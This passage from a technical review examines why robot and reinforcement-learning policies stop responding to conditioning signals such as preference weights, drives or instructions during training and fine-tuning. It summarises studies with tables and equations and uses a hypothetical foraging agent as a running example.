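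After the full five million training steps, D3PO scored 4.03 on the humanoid, against 2.08 for the best competing method, and it also led on a building-control task with nine objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues compute expected utility from the return the policy earns under each preference, rather than from the best outcome it can produce under any preference. This makes their utility scores more informative than the usual ones, but a capable policy that ignored its weights could still score well. Sweeping the weights would show whether D3PO is more controllable.

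### Less interference, but a weaker response

Huang and colleagues did run such sweeps, to test how control depends on the stage at which an algorithm sums its objectives. They trained a simulated G1 humanoid to walk with adjustable preferences for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. One version summed the rewards and had a single critic output. The others had a critic for each objective and summed either the advantages or, as in D3PO, the separately clipped losses. None used a diversity penalty. They then repeated the comparison on a different humanoid in another simulation framework, MimicKit. They trained every version three times, for 1.2 billion steps each time.

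In the table, Self-PRR is again a weight's effect on its own objective, Cross-PRR is its effect on the other objectives, and selectivity is the ratio of their averages.

| Robot | What the algorithm adds | Self-PRR | Cross-PRR | Selectivity | Walking task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
| G1 | advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| G1 | clipped losses | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
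| MimicKit | rewards | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit | advantages | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit | clipped losses | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.858 |

On the G1, separate critics raised selectivity from 1.61 to 2.16 but roughly halved the objectives' average response to their own weights, from 0.454 to 0.232. Selectivity improved only because the unwanted effects shrank proportionally more than the wanted ones. On the MimicKit humanoid, separate critics reduced interference with little downside, and Self-PRR differed by only about as much as it varied between training runs.

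On the G1, the policy came close to bypassing the smoothness weight when the algorithm added advantages, which the averages don't show. Raising that weight from 0 to 1 would have raised the smoothness score by only about 0.009, and the higher weight brought the higher score in 53% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. When the algorithm added rewards instead, the corresponding figures were 0.165 and 89%. Adding advantages rather than rewards also reduced the response to the energy weight from 0.295 to 0.040 and the response to the arm-swing weight from 0.703 to 0.240, while the response to the step-width weight hardly changed. Separate critics therefore don't guarantee that every signal keeps its influence, and here three of the five signals lost most of theirs.

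It is unclear why the G1 policies with separate critics responded weakly. They also scored about half as well on the walking task, which had a fixed weight in every version, so the weak response may be because they learned less in the same number of steps. Huang and colleagues suggest a trade-off between range and precision, but the MimicKit results show that it isn't inevitable.

Clipping each objective separately was not consistently better than adding the advantages, and it did worse in a driving simulator with nine objectives. Self-PRR there was 0.0263 with added advantages, 0.0015 with added clipped losses and 0.0028 with added rewards. Only the version with added advantages had a stronger effect on the intended objective than on the others, and the difference was slight. The ranking is tentative because the reported variation in that test comes from repeated evaluations, not repeated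 training. Still, D3PO's large gains on its own benchmarks evidently don't carry over to every robot, at least without its diversity penalty and its rescaling.

Separate critics look most useful for a forager if raising hunger might also disturb how it drinks or rests. These experiments give no reason to expect separate critics to prevent a policy from ignoring hunger.

### Giving the signal only to the critic

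A policy may not need the signal as input even when its critic does. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that carry out long tasks in stages, such as putting a pan in the sink, placing a sponge in it and turning on the tap. The signal is the current subgoal, which both the policy and the critic usually receive. When the researchers gave it only to the critic, the policy learned more smoothly and succeeded more often on a task where the robot hangs a tool on a frame. They suspect that the subgoal input disrupts the policy when one stage ends and the next begins.

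VADAR's critic predicts a value for every subgoal at every step, and the policy learns to maximize a weighted sum of those values, including the values of later subgoals. This prevents some short-sighted behaviour. For example, policies trained on the current subgoal alone would put a kettle on a tray where it left no room for the mug. On the pan task, VADAR's success rate was nearly double that of the best alternative. When Saxena and colleagues added the subgoal back as an input to the policy but kept the weighted sum, it did about as well, so the input was neither necessary nor harmful on this task.

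Much of the benefit seems to come from better value estimates, and separate predictions can evidently help a network learn even when they don't affect its choices. In one test, the critic learned all the subgoals but the policy used only the value for the final one. That policy still did far better on the longest tasks than one whose critic had learned only the final goal. Training a single value on the summed subgoal rewards worked worse than VADAR and failed on the harder tasks, even though the two are equivalent in theory when the weights are fixed.

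These results depend on the state revealing the current subgoal, and states often don't reveal drives. A robot can usually see whether the pan is in the sink, so its policy can justifiably ignore a separate subgoal signal. The forager can't see its hunger at the fork. If only its critic received the drives, the policy would have to choose the same turn whatever the drives were. With the food and water heads from the start of this section and hunger weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total is 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right. The policy would learn to always go left, so conditioning only the critic would itself cause the policy to bypass the drives.

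### Letting the critic choose at run time

An experiment by Saxena and colleagues suggests a way to let the drives influence the choice of action again, even when there are too many actions to compare. They froze a policy that had learned from demonstrations, let it propose four short sequences of actions, and had the critic pick the one with the highest weighted value. The weights depended on which subgoals the robot had completed. Success rose from 23% to 55% on a tea-making task and from 32% to 77% on the tool-hanging task. With a critic trained only on the final goal, the success rates were 23% and 44%.

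A forager's policy could likewise propose several routes, and its value heads could choose between them using the current drive levels. The drives would again be fixed multipliers in the decision, so further training of the policy couldn't disconnect them, but it could narrow the range of routes proposed. If the water is to the right and the policy comes to suggest the left turn 90% of the time, four independent suggestions will include a right turn only $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ of the time, and even a very thirsty forager will miss the water on about two trips in three.

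## What keeps the dependence in place over long training?

A policy that follows its motive signal early in training can later stop following it, even while its training loss keeps falling. The clearest measurements of this come from transformers whose signal was a set of worked examples. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to name handwritten characters. Each input showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth for the network to name. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the examples or memorize it.

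The test inputs gave familiar characters random new labels, so a network could beat 50% only by reading the examples, not by recalling labels it had memorized. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million. Deeper networks lost the ability about as fast as shallow ones, but having more characters to memorize slowed the decline.

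Here the examples correspond to a motive signal, and the memorized labels correspond to a visible cue that makes the signal redundant. The parallel is loose because the examples supplied facts, not a motive. Still, a forager that passes a sweep after a million steps could plausibly fail the same sweep later.

### Weights that nothing maintains

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the decline with a simplified model of a small transformer. One part of the model memorizes labels, another reads the examples, and the model adds their outputs. The gradient that first builds the example-reading part is proportional to the average probability that memory alone still gives to the wrong label. As memory improves, less error remains for the examples to correct. Weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights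 slightly at every update, can then erode the example-reading part.

In their transformer, this happened when weight decay was stronger on the part that read the examples than on the part that memorized. Singh and colleagues found that a general penalty on large weights had the opposite effect and seemed to preserve the use of examples. A simple calculation shows why the balance matters. Suppose the forager's score for food is $wm + vc$, where the motive $m$ and the cue $c$ are both $\pm 1$ and always agree. If training adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_w w^2 + \lambda_v v^2)$ to the loss, the best weights satisfy $\lambda_w w = \lambda_v v$, and the motive's share of the score is

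$$\frac{w}{w+v} = \frac{\lambda_v}{\lambda_w + \lambda_v}$$

The motive supplies half the score when the weight penalties are equal, but only 9% when the penalty on its weight is ten times as heavy. It would be sensible to exempt the weights on a drive input from weight decay, or at least to penalize them no more than the rest of the network.

The outcome can also depend on chance. When Nguyen and Reddy trained on roughly 10,000 items, identical setups led to either memorizing or reading the examples, depending on the random seed. A researcher who compares two conditioning designs with one training run each could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the design.

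A response to a motive signal could also fade because gates saturate or because the network generally loses its ability to learn. This is inferred from how networks train and hasn't been measured for motive signals. A sigmoid gate that has drifted close to 0 or 1 is slow to recover. A ReLU unit whose input has become negative in every situation outputs zero, receives no gradient and can't recover by itself. When food has been plentiful for a long time, a forager might lose the units that responded to severe hunger and be slow to relearn the response when food runs short.

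The forager's success may contribute to this. Once it eats regularly, its hunger might rarely exceed 0.3, so its recent experience would not correct what it does at 0.9. No experiment here measures this for a drive, but there is detailed evidence of a similar narrowing with preference weights.

### Preference coverage collapse

Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the state it reached as its goal. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) test whether this also works for preferences, by replacing the trade-off the agent was asked for with the one it achieved.

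Suppose a forager with weights of 0.2 on food and 0.8 on water happens to find three units of food and one of water. Relabelling stores the trip as if its weights had been 0.75 and 0.25. But the forager wasn't pursuing that trade-off, and a forager that was might have found much more food. If many trips end this way, the critic learns mostly about weights near 0.75 and 0.25 and is rarely trained on others.

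The experiments crossed four algorithms with nine simulated control tasks, usually with 16 random seeds and 150,000 training steps. One cause of harm was an error in the standard procedure, which replaces negative outcomes with zero before converting them to weights. An objective that is always negative, such as an energy penalty, can therefore never receive any weight. On the four tasks with such an objective, this made 86 to 100% of the new labels uninformative. Rescaling each objective removed all the harm on one version of the ant task, changing the effect from −1.41 to +0.04 standard deviations.

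In the main results, which use the corrected procedure, relabelling still reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and helped in only one. To measure what the agents had lost, Bonin and colleagues counted the preferences for which an agent achieved less than 90% of the utility of an agent trained without relabelling. Where relabelling reduced utility, this "abandoned preference mass" averaged 69%. It correlated with the loss of utility (−0.73), partly because both numbers come from the same final results.

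An experiment with a hopping robot gives better evidence about the cause. Relabelling half of the stored steps did not hurt performance. Relabelling three quarters lowered it by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5. Keeping a minority of the original preferences was apparently enough to keep the critic's range wide.

Noisy labels don't explain the damage. The critic's prediction errors were smaller on relabelled steps than on the original ones in 34 of 36 combinations, and using a less noisy estimate of the achieved trade-off recovered only 7% of the loss. The critic fitted a narrow set of preferences well, so its errors alone would not have revealed the problem.

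The proposed fix mixes the two sets of weights:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}$$

The forager's trip would then be stored with weights of about 0.34 and 0.66. With this one setting, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered, and the abandoned mass fell from 69% to 6%. One combination that relabelling had left unharmed got worse. In most cases, though, mixing only undid the harm from relabelling, and not relabelling at all would have done the same. The exception was one algorithm on the ant, where full relabelling raised utility by 1.03 standard deviations and mixing raised it by 2.42.

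These measurements show that agents lost useful behaviours, which isn't quite the same as bypass. The coverage statistics use the best outcome in an agent's whole set of results, so only a sweep across preferences could show whether each one still produced its own behaviour. Combining relabelling with D3PO's diversity penalty might resist the collapse, but this also remains untested.

### Varying the signal independently of the situation

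Bonin and colleagues also relabelled experience with preferences drawn at random, regardless of what the agent had done. This had no clear effect on either task they tried (−0.15 and +0.12 standard deviations). The relabelling is valid because the algorithm stores a separate reward for each objective, so it can calculate a step's reward under any preference weights.

Drives should allow something similar. If the log shows that a meal added 0.4 to the forager's energy, the designer can recompute the reward for any level of hunger. A forager that was 0.8 short gets a reward of 0.4, while one that was only 0.1 short overshoots by 0.3 and gets a reward of -0.2. One recorded meal could train the critic on many hunger levels, provided the designer also updates the hunger at the next step and hunger doesn't change how the world responds to the forager's actions.

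A designer can also randomize the drives while the agent is acting. Suppose the sun predicts the greater need 95% of the time, and the designer resets hunger and thirst at random on a fifth of trips. The sun then predicts the greater need on $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ of trips, and an imitator that ignores its drives loses 0.58 bits at the fork instead of 0.29. Resetting the drives only at the start of a long life would help less, because the forager's eating and drinking soon return them to their usual range.

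When the signal in a recorded demonstration is changed, the recording doesn't show the right action for the new value. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates the missing action. At points in a recording where a robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes another instruction that fits the same view, along with a simple command such as "turn left". A small policy that already follows such commands then generates the movement.

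They give an information-theoretic reason to expect this to work. Let $\ell$ be the instruction, $c$ the simple command, $a$ the action and $o$ the view. Then

$$I(a;\ell\mid o) \ge H(c\mid o) - H(c\mid \ell,o)$$

If every view comes with only one command, the right side is zero. If each view comes with four equally common commands and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction must carry at least 2 bits about the action. At the forager's fork, equal numbers of trips to food and water from the same view would guarantee at least 1 bit.

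Glossop and colleagues added 86,000 generated movements to the training data of a navigation robot and tested it on 27 instructions in three real environments. The resulting model performed 27% better than an otherwise identical one trained without them. In a separate test with a robot arm, the method doubled the success rate when other objects made the task ambiguous, but hardly changed it when the scene made the task obvious. Human judges rated only about 70% of the generated instructions as correct, so the method evidently tolerates many errors.

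A smaller network with FiLM, trained on the same navigation data, could follow simple instructions but struggled with complex ones. The larger model had the advantage of a pretrained vision-language model, so the comparison is weak evidence about FiLM itself.

Instead of generating actions, *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) pairs a familiar view with a new instruction and trains the policy on existing demonstrations of the skill the instruction calls for. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement regardless of what the robot sees. Counterfactual training for a forager should therefore vary the food's location as well as the agent's hunger.

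### Penalizing the wrong response

Changing the data leaves the training objective alone. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, change the objective for policies that receive a target return. During training, they shift the target by a random amount $\delta$ and ask a critic to rate the policy's action before and after the shift. If $Q$ and $Q^\delta$ are the two ratings, the penalty is

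$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} |Q^\delta - Q| & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,(Q^\delta - Q) < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a higher target lowers the rating from 52 to 49, the penalty is 3. If the rating rises to 55 or stays at 52, the penalty is zero, so a policy that completely ignores its target is not penalized. The penalty controls the direction of the response, while the ordinary imitation loss determines its size. D3PO's penalty controls the size but not the direction, so the two penalties might work well together.

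Yang and Zhang varied the target return across its range on nine locomotion datasets and measured the typical gap between the target and the return the agent achieved.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Yang and Zhang's method | 9.01 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.58 |
| Decision Transformer | 21.39 |
| QCS | 32.81 |
| QT | 34.22 |

The network also contains a small convolution layer that helps the target's influence spread. Without it, the mean error was still only about 12.8, so the layer can't account for the whole improvement. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had lower errors than this method on two of the three datasets for the hopping robot.

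QT and QCS train a Decision Transformer to choose actions that a critic rates highly, whatever the target return. They earn more reward than the original Decision Transformer but respond less accurately to the target. A policy could likewise respond less accurately to its drive if a designer added an objective that favoured one behaviour at every drive level, such as a bonus for speed. A reward computed from the drive itself wouldn't create this conflict.

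The critic's training matters too. Yang and Zhang train it on what the policy would do under raised targets. When they stopped raising the targets on one dataset, the policy followed low targets less accurately, possibly because the critic could no longer tell poor actions apart.

### Separating the signal from the habit

LangForce and APT start from the idea that a robot policy should learn separately what people usually do in a scene and what the instruction adds. The objective behind LangForce is the log-likelihood ratio

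$$\log\frac{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{image and action})}{P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{image})}$$

The score is high when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than from the image alone. It is zero when the action would be the same in that scene whatever the instruction.

By Bayes' rule, the same ratio measures how much more likely the instruction makes the action. To compare the action's probability with and without the instruction, Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens to the vision-language model and let only those tokens reach the action module. The model processes each example twice. In one pass the tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, and in the other they come after it. The model learns to predict the action in both passes, and an extra term rewards it for predicting the instruction.

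That extra term departs from the theory. Lian and colleagues compute it in the pass where the tokens have access only to the image, so the tokens can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. The term therefore trains the model to guess the instruction from the scene. Its benefit may come partly from continuing to train the language model on language, which would fit their observation that their model could still hold a conversation while the ordinary one produced gibberish.

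The method improved results, whatever the mechanism. On SimplerEnv, success rose from 55.2% to 57.5% with the tokens alone and to 66.5% with the full method. A real robot arm picked up and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. Better grasping could explain part of both gains.

Xu and colleagues' method, APT, teaches a policy to act from images before teaching it to follow instructions. It first trains a ten-layer action network on images and movements, with the instruction hidden and the vision-language model frozen. It then inserts ten more layers, reveals the instruction and trains everything together. Learned gates control how much each layer of the vision-language model contributes. Xu and colleagues argue that once the action network has learned all it can from images, only the instruction can reduce the loss further.

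The same would be true of an ordinary policy that had already settled on using the images, so this argument doesn't fully explain the benefit. Another of the paper's explanations may matter more. An untrained action network sends noisy gradients into the vision-language model and damages its language understanding. In a controlled comparison on a simulated pick-and-place task, adding the first stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers.

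Xu and colleagues also tested several models on LIBERO-PRO, which either moves the objects but keeps the instruction the same, or changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. The table shows success rates, in percent, averaged over LIBERO-PRO's four task sets.

| Model | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| LangForce | 6.8 | 21.0 |
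| APT | 27.0 | 27.8 |

LangForce responded to new instructions far better than π0.5 but did worse when objects were moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that it depends so heavily on the instruction that it makes too little use of the image. APT avoided this trade-off, but its success rates are also low, and the models differ in size and training data. A forager with the equivalent problem would respond strongly to hunger but walk to where the food used to be.

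Both methods contrast behaviour with and without the signal during training, whereas *When Vision Overrides Language* makes a similar contrast when the robot acts. Applying APT to drives would mean teaching the forager to move around before connecting its hunger signal. But if the sun predicted the correct turn 95% of the time, the first stage would teach the forager to follow the sun, and only the remaining 5% of trips could correct this in the second stage.

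### Continuing to train on what the signal needs

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how to preserve a robot's response to language. It mixed other data into robot training, either throughout or only in a first phase, and compared 89 policies over 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts at tasks.

Training on questions and answers about images improved instruction following. It helped more when it continued into the second phase, especially with objects that were absent from the robot data. Descriptions of human videos also helped in both phases. Captions for the robot's own recordings helped only in the first phase, probably because they added nothing new later. Extra training on actions converted into discrete tokens did not help significantly.

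Training on robot data alone weakened the vision-language model's knowledge of images and words. None of the added data significantly changed success on familiar tasks, so testing only those tasks would not have shown the difference. With all the useful data combined, the robot completed 69.4% of the work in the real-world language tests, a 45.3% improvement over training on robot data alone.

A forager could not learn what hunger means from any large collection of outside data. The closest equivalent would be to reserve, throughout training, a share of trips on which the drives alone determine the right turn. Those trips would keep some error for the drive input to correct. The example-reading part of Nguyen and Reddy's network had lost this kind of remaining error.

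### The missing experiment

A search found no study that tracks dependence on a conditioning signal across checkpoints for two or more architectures. Singh and colleagues followed networks through training, but all were transformers that received the signal in the same way. Xu and colleagues applied two-stage training to three ways of connecting language to actions, and found the smallest gain where the action network used the vision-language model's features at every layer without a gate. They measured only success at the end of training. *VLA-Trace* (2026) says it is still unclear how robot training reshapes what a VLA inherits from its vision-language model.

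The forager would be a cheap way to fill this gap:

1. Let food and water swap sides at random, and let the sun predict the greater need on 95% of trips.
2. Train concatenation, gating, FiLM, a hypernetwork and separate value heads with ten seeds each. Match the total number of trainable parameters, including those that generate gates or weights. Continue for 100 times as long as reward takes to level off.
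3. At 20 checkpoints, freeze a copy of each policy and sweep hunger and thirst separately over five levels, with 1,000 trips per level. Repeat the sweeps with a misleading sun.
4. At each checkpoint, also record the range of drives in recent experience, the size of the weights on the drive inputs and the share of gates close to 0 or 1.
5. Train a second group with frequent random resets of the drives, but let the sun follow the new values so that it stays 95% reliable. Train a third group without weight decay on the drive inputs.

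The sweeps with an ordinary sun would take 30 million short trips, 10 million for each of the three groups, which is manageable in a small simulation. The main result would be how long each design keeps at least half of its peak response to each drive. If responses lasted longer in the second group, the likely cause of fading would be a narrow range of experience, and if they lasted longer in the third, it would be weight decay.

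## Does the dependence survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, narrower dataset, usually to adapt a finished policy to a new place or task. That dataset may contain only one value of the motive signal. For example, the forager might learn its way around a new site over a few mornings and be hungry the whole time. The equations for a single layer show how this training can change its behaviour when it is thirsty.

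### One layer, one value of the signal

Suppose the signal stays at $m_0$ throughout fine-tuning, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With concatenation, $y = W_x x + W_m m + b$, and one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes the signal's weights by

$$\Delta W_m = -\eta\, g\, m_0^{\top}$$

This update shifts the output at another value $m'$ by $-\eta\, g\,(m_0 \cdot m')$. FiLM and hypernetworks give the same factor if a linear generator computes the scales as $\gamma(m) = \gamma_0 + \Gamma m$, the shifts as $\beta(m) = \beta_0 + Bm$, or the weights as $W(m) = W_0 + \sum_k m_k W_k$.

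| Design | Gradient on the signal's weights |
|---|---|
| Concatenation | $g\,m_0^{\top}$ for $W_m$ |
| FiLM | $\big(g \odot (Wx+b)\big)\,m_0^{\top}$ for $\Gamma$, and $g\,m_0^{\top}$ for $B$ |
| Hypernetwork | $m_{0,k}\;g\,x^{\top}$ for each $W_k$ |

Because $m_0$ never changes, the factor $m_0 \cdot m'$ remains after any number of steps. If hunger and thirst are 0.8 and 0.2 during fine-tuning, the dot product is 0.68 at those levels and 0.32 when they are reversed. The shift through these weights is therefore 47% as large for the thirsty forager as for the hungry one. The same is true of value heads if fine-tuning adjusts their weighted total, because the food head's share of the gradient is proportional to hunger and the water head's to thirst.

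When $m_0 = 0$, the signal's weights get no gradient at all. But the weights that serve every motive still move. With concatenation, the full change at a new observation $x'$ and signal $m'$ is

$$\Delta y = \Delta W_x\, x' + (1 + m_0 \cdot m')\,\Delta b$$

and with a hypernetwork that also generates the biases it is $(1 + m_0 \cdot m')(\Delta W_0\, x' + \Delta b_0)$. Drives that start at zero can't make $m_0 \cdot m'$ negative, so the shared change reaches every motive in full. There is one exception. If the motive is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the hypernetwork's factor is zero for the opposite motive, and its generated layer stays the same there. Any ordinary layers before or after it still change, though, so none of these designs is protected by its algebra alone.

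These formulas assume plain gradient descent with one learning rate. Adam, a more common optimizer, rescales each weight's update separately, so the proportionality is only approximate. Weight decay shrinks even weights that get no gradient.

### A hungry forager at a new site

Suppose the forager chooses food with probability $\sigma(wh + b)$, where $h$ is its hunger, $w = 4$ and $b = -2$. It then prefers food when $h$ is above a threshold of 0.5. We fine-tune it at $h = 0.8$, where food is always the right choice. The table shows the threshold after fine-tuning, depending on which weights we train and for how long.

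| Weights that change | Food chosen 95% of the time at $h = 0.8$ | Food chosen 99.8% of the time at $h = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ and $b$ | 0.19 | food at every level |
| $b$ only | 0.05 | food at every level |
| $w$ only | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The forager stops going to water even though every example in the fine-tuning data was correct. In the first row, the hunger weight $w$ rises from 4 to 6.3 while hunger loses its effect on the choice. In the second row, the hunger signal is measured from 0.8, so that $m_0 = 0$. The hunger weight there stays at exactly 4, and the forager loses its response faster than in the first row. Checking the size of the signal's weights therefore cannot replace a sweep.

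### Changed instructions in familiar scenes

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from robot policies, which are conditioned on instructions rather than drives. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced the LIBERO-CF benchmark, which gives 50 new tasks in familiar layouts to models fine-tuned on LIBERO. Some tasks name an object that was only part of the background in training, and others name one absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. A robot can touch both in the same run. All figures are percentages.

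| Model | LIBERO success | LIBERO success, no instruction | LIBERO-CF: named object | LIBERO-CF: original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed a changed instruction. These LIBERO models did not use FiLM, which had fixed this problem in the same model on the two-armed robot, so the result does not show whether FiLM would have helped.

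π0 fell to 18.5% without an instruction, so it clearly needed one, but it still reached the named object in only 28.8% of trials. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a similar contrast by patching the internal activations of π0.5 and another model. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that named an object missing from the scene.

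The familiar object seems to suppress the policy's response to instructions, which partly survives fine-tuning. When the researchers removed that object from one set of scenes and kept the same instructions, π0.5 reached the named object in 68.5% of trials, up from 39.3%. They tested only fine-tuned models, however, so LIBERO-CF can't show how well the models followed instructions before fine-tuning.

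Adding a few demonstrations of alternative tasks can help preserve the dependence during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. Across four alternative instructions, success rose from 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives to 8 with one of each and 22 with two. This fits the earlier evidence on counterfactual data, though ten trials per instruction is a small sample.

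### Amplifying what remains

Counterfactual Action Guidance, from the same researchers, leaves the fine-tuned policy alone and corrects its actions as it runs. It computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the forager would veer 30 degrees left without its drive signal and 10 degrees left with it, because thirst pulls it weakly to the right. At $\omega = 1.5$ it goes straight ahead, and at $\omega = 3$ it veers 30 degrees right. If the signal has no effect, the two actions are equal and changing $\omega$ makes no difference.

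With guidance, π0.5 reached the named object in 40.5% of trials, up from 30.8%, when the same model supplied both actions. When a separate model trained only on images supplied the second action, π0.5 reached the object in 46.3% of trials, and complete success rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT, which had a weaker response to amplify, reached the named object in only 11.3% of trials even at $\omega = 3$.

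The guidance also lowers success on familiar tasks. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* retested the version without a separate model, π0.5's success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. For drives, the natural equivalent of the image-only model is a policy trained without the drive input, since setting hunger to zero wouldn't remove the motive.

The LIBERO-CF paper fine-tuned π0.5 while randomly dropping the instruction, so that a single model would learn to act both with and without one. Even with guidance, this version reached the named object in only 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for ordinary π0.5 on the same set of scenes. Dropping the instruction had trained the model to produce the familiar action without it. A designer who randomly blanks a drive input during fine-tuning, perhaps to make the policy robust to a broken sensor, risks the same result.

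### Lost or overridden?

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The researchers moved an object in the scene and measured the attention from the words naming it to its new position, relative to the average for the image. They did this for the original vision-language model, the base policy after general robot training, and the policy after LIBERO fine-tuning.

Attention followed the object in the original model and in the π0.5 base policy. After LIBERO fine-tuning, π0.5's attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average. In the base versions of π0 and its variant π0-FAST, attention to the object had already fallen below the average, and it stayed near the average after fine-tuning (0.8 and 1.2 times). All three policies learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations, so the difference arose earlier, in robot pretraining. A designer who finds a response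 missing after fine-tuning should therefore test the base policy before concluding that fine-tuning removed it.

Fine-tuned π0.5 still usually went to where the object had been in training, so its attention was not a reliable guide to its behaviour. To find out why, the researchers separately blocked two routes from the instruction to the action module, one through the image tokens and one direct. They counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object in 200 episodes.

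| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The route through the image guided the robot to the object, while the direct route pulled it toward the old location. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same location there, so fine-tuning on those scenes created no pressure to weaken the harmful direct route.

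The researchers then strengthened the first route's influence on the movement and cancelled that of the second, without retraining the model. In tests with moved objects from one LIBERO suite, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The gain depended on what the model had retained. The correction didn't help with a barbecue sauce bottle whose name drew little of the model's attention to the right object.

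A forager's hunger could likewise affect its behavior through two routes. One would make food more attractive wherever it is, and the other would trigger a turn toward the food's usual location. Fine-tuning at one site would preserve both routes.

### The same data, trained differently

The choice of training method matters even when the data stay the same. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0.5 with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

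$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right)$$

This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. Zhang and Bisk expected such solutions to keep more of what the model had already learned.

The table compares SAM with gentler forms of ordinary fine-tuning on LIBERO-PRO tasks that name a different object in a familiar scene. The last column gives the change in success rate on the original tasks, in percentage points, relative to standard π0.5.

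| Method | Success with a new instruction (%) | Change on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 29.7 | −8.1 |
| Lower learning rate | 35.6 | −1.4 |
| Lower learning rate, weight decay | 37.7 | −1.4 |
| Lower learning rate, averaged weights | 34.6 | −1.8 |
| Lower learning rate, SAM | 42.2 | −1.1 |

LoRA keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them, yet it did worst on both measures, so changing few parameters evidently doesn't ensure that a policy keeps its old responses. Applying SAM only to the vision, language or action part gave about 37%, so the damage doesn't seem to be confined to one component.

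Zhang and Bisk collected 50 demonstrations on a real robot arm in each of five layouts, always of a single task, and then asked for a different object. SAM raised average success from 13.8% to 36.3%, but most attempts still failed, and it roughly doubles the computation. SAM doesn't separate the responses that matter from those that don't, so the policy's response to a drive that barely affects the loss could still weaken.

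Another approach blends the policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports good results on real and simulated robots but doesn't fully explain why merging works. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) breaks the weight difference between a robot policy and its original vision-language model into components and learns how much of each to keep. A designer could use a drive sweep as well as a performance test to choose the blend. For the forager, keeping half of the change in the upper right cell of the table gives $w = 5.2$ and $b = -0.5$, which restores a preference for water only when hunger is below about 0.1.

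### Freezing part of the network

Because training the shared weights causes much of the damage, an obvious precaution is to freeze some of them. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied how gradients from a new, untrained action module can damage a pretrained vision-language model's ability to understand language, a problem that APT also addresses.

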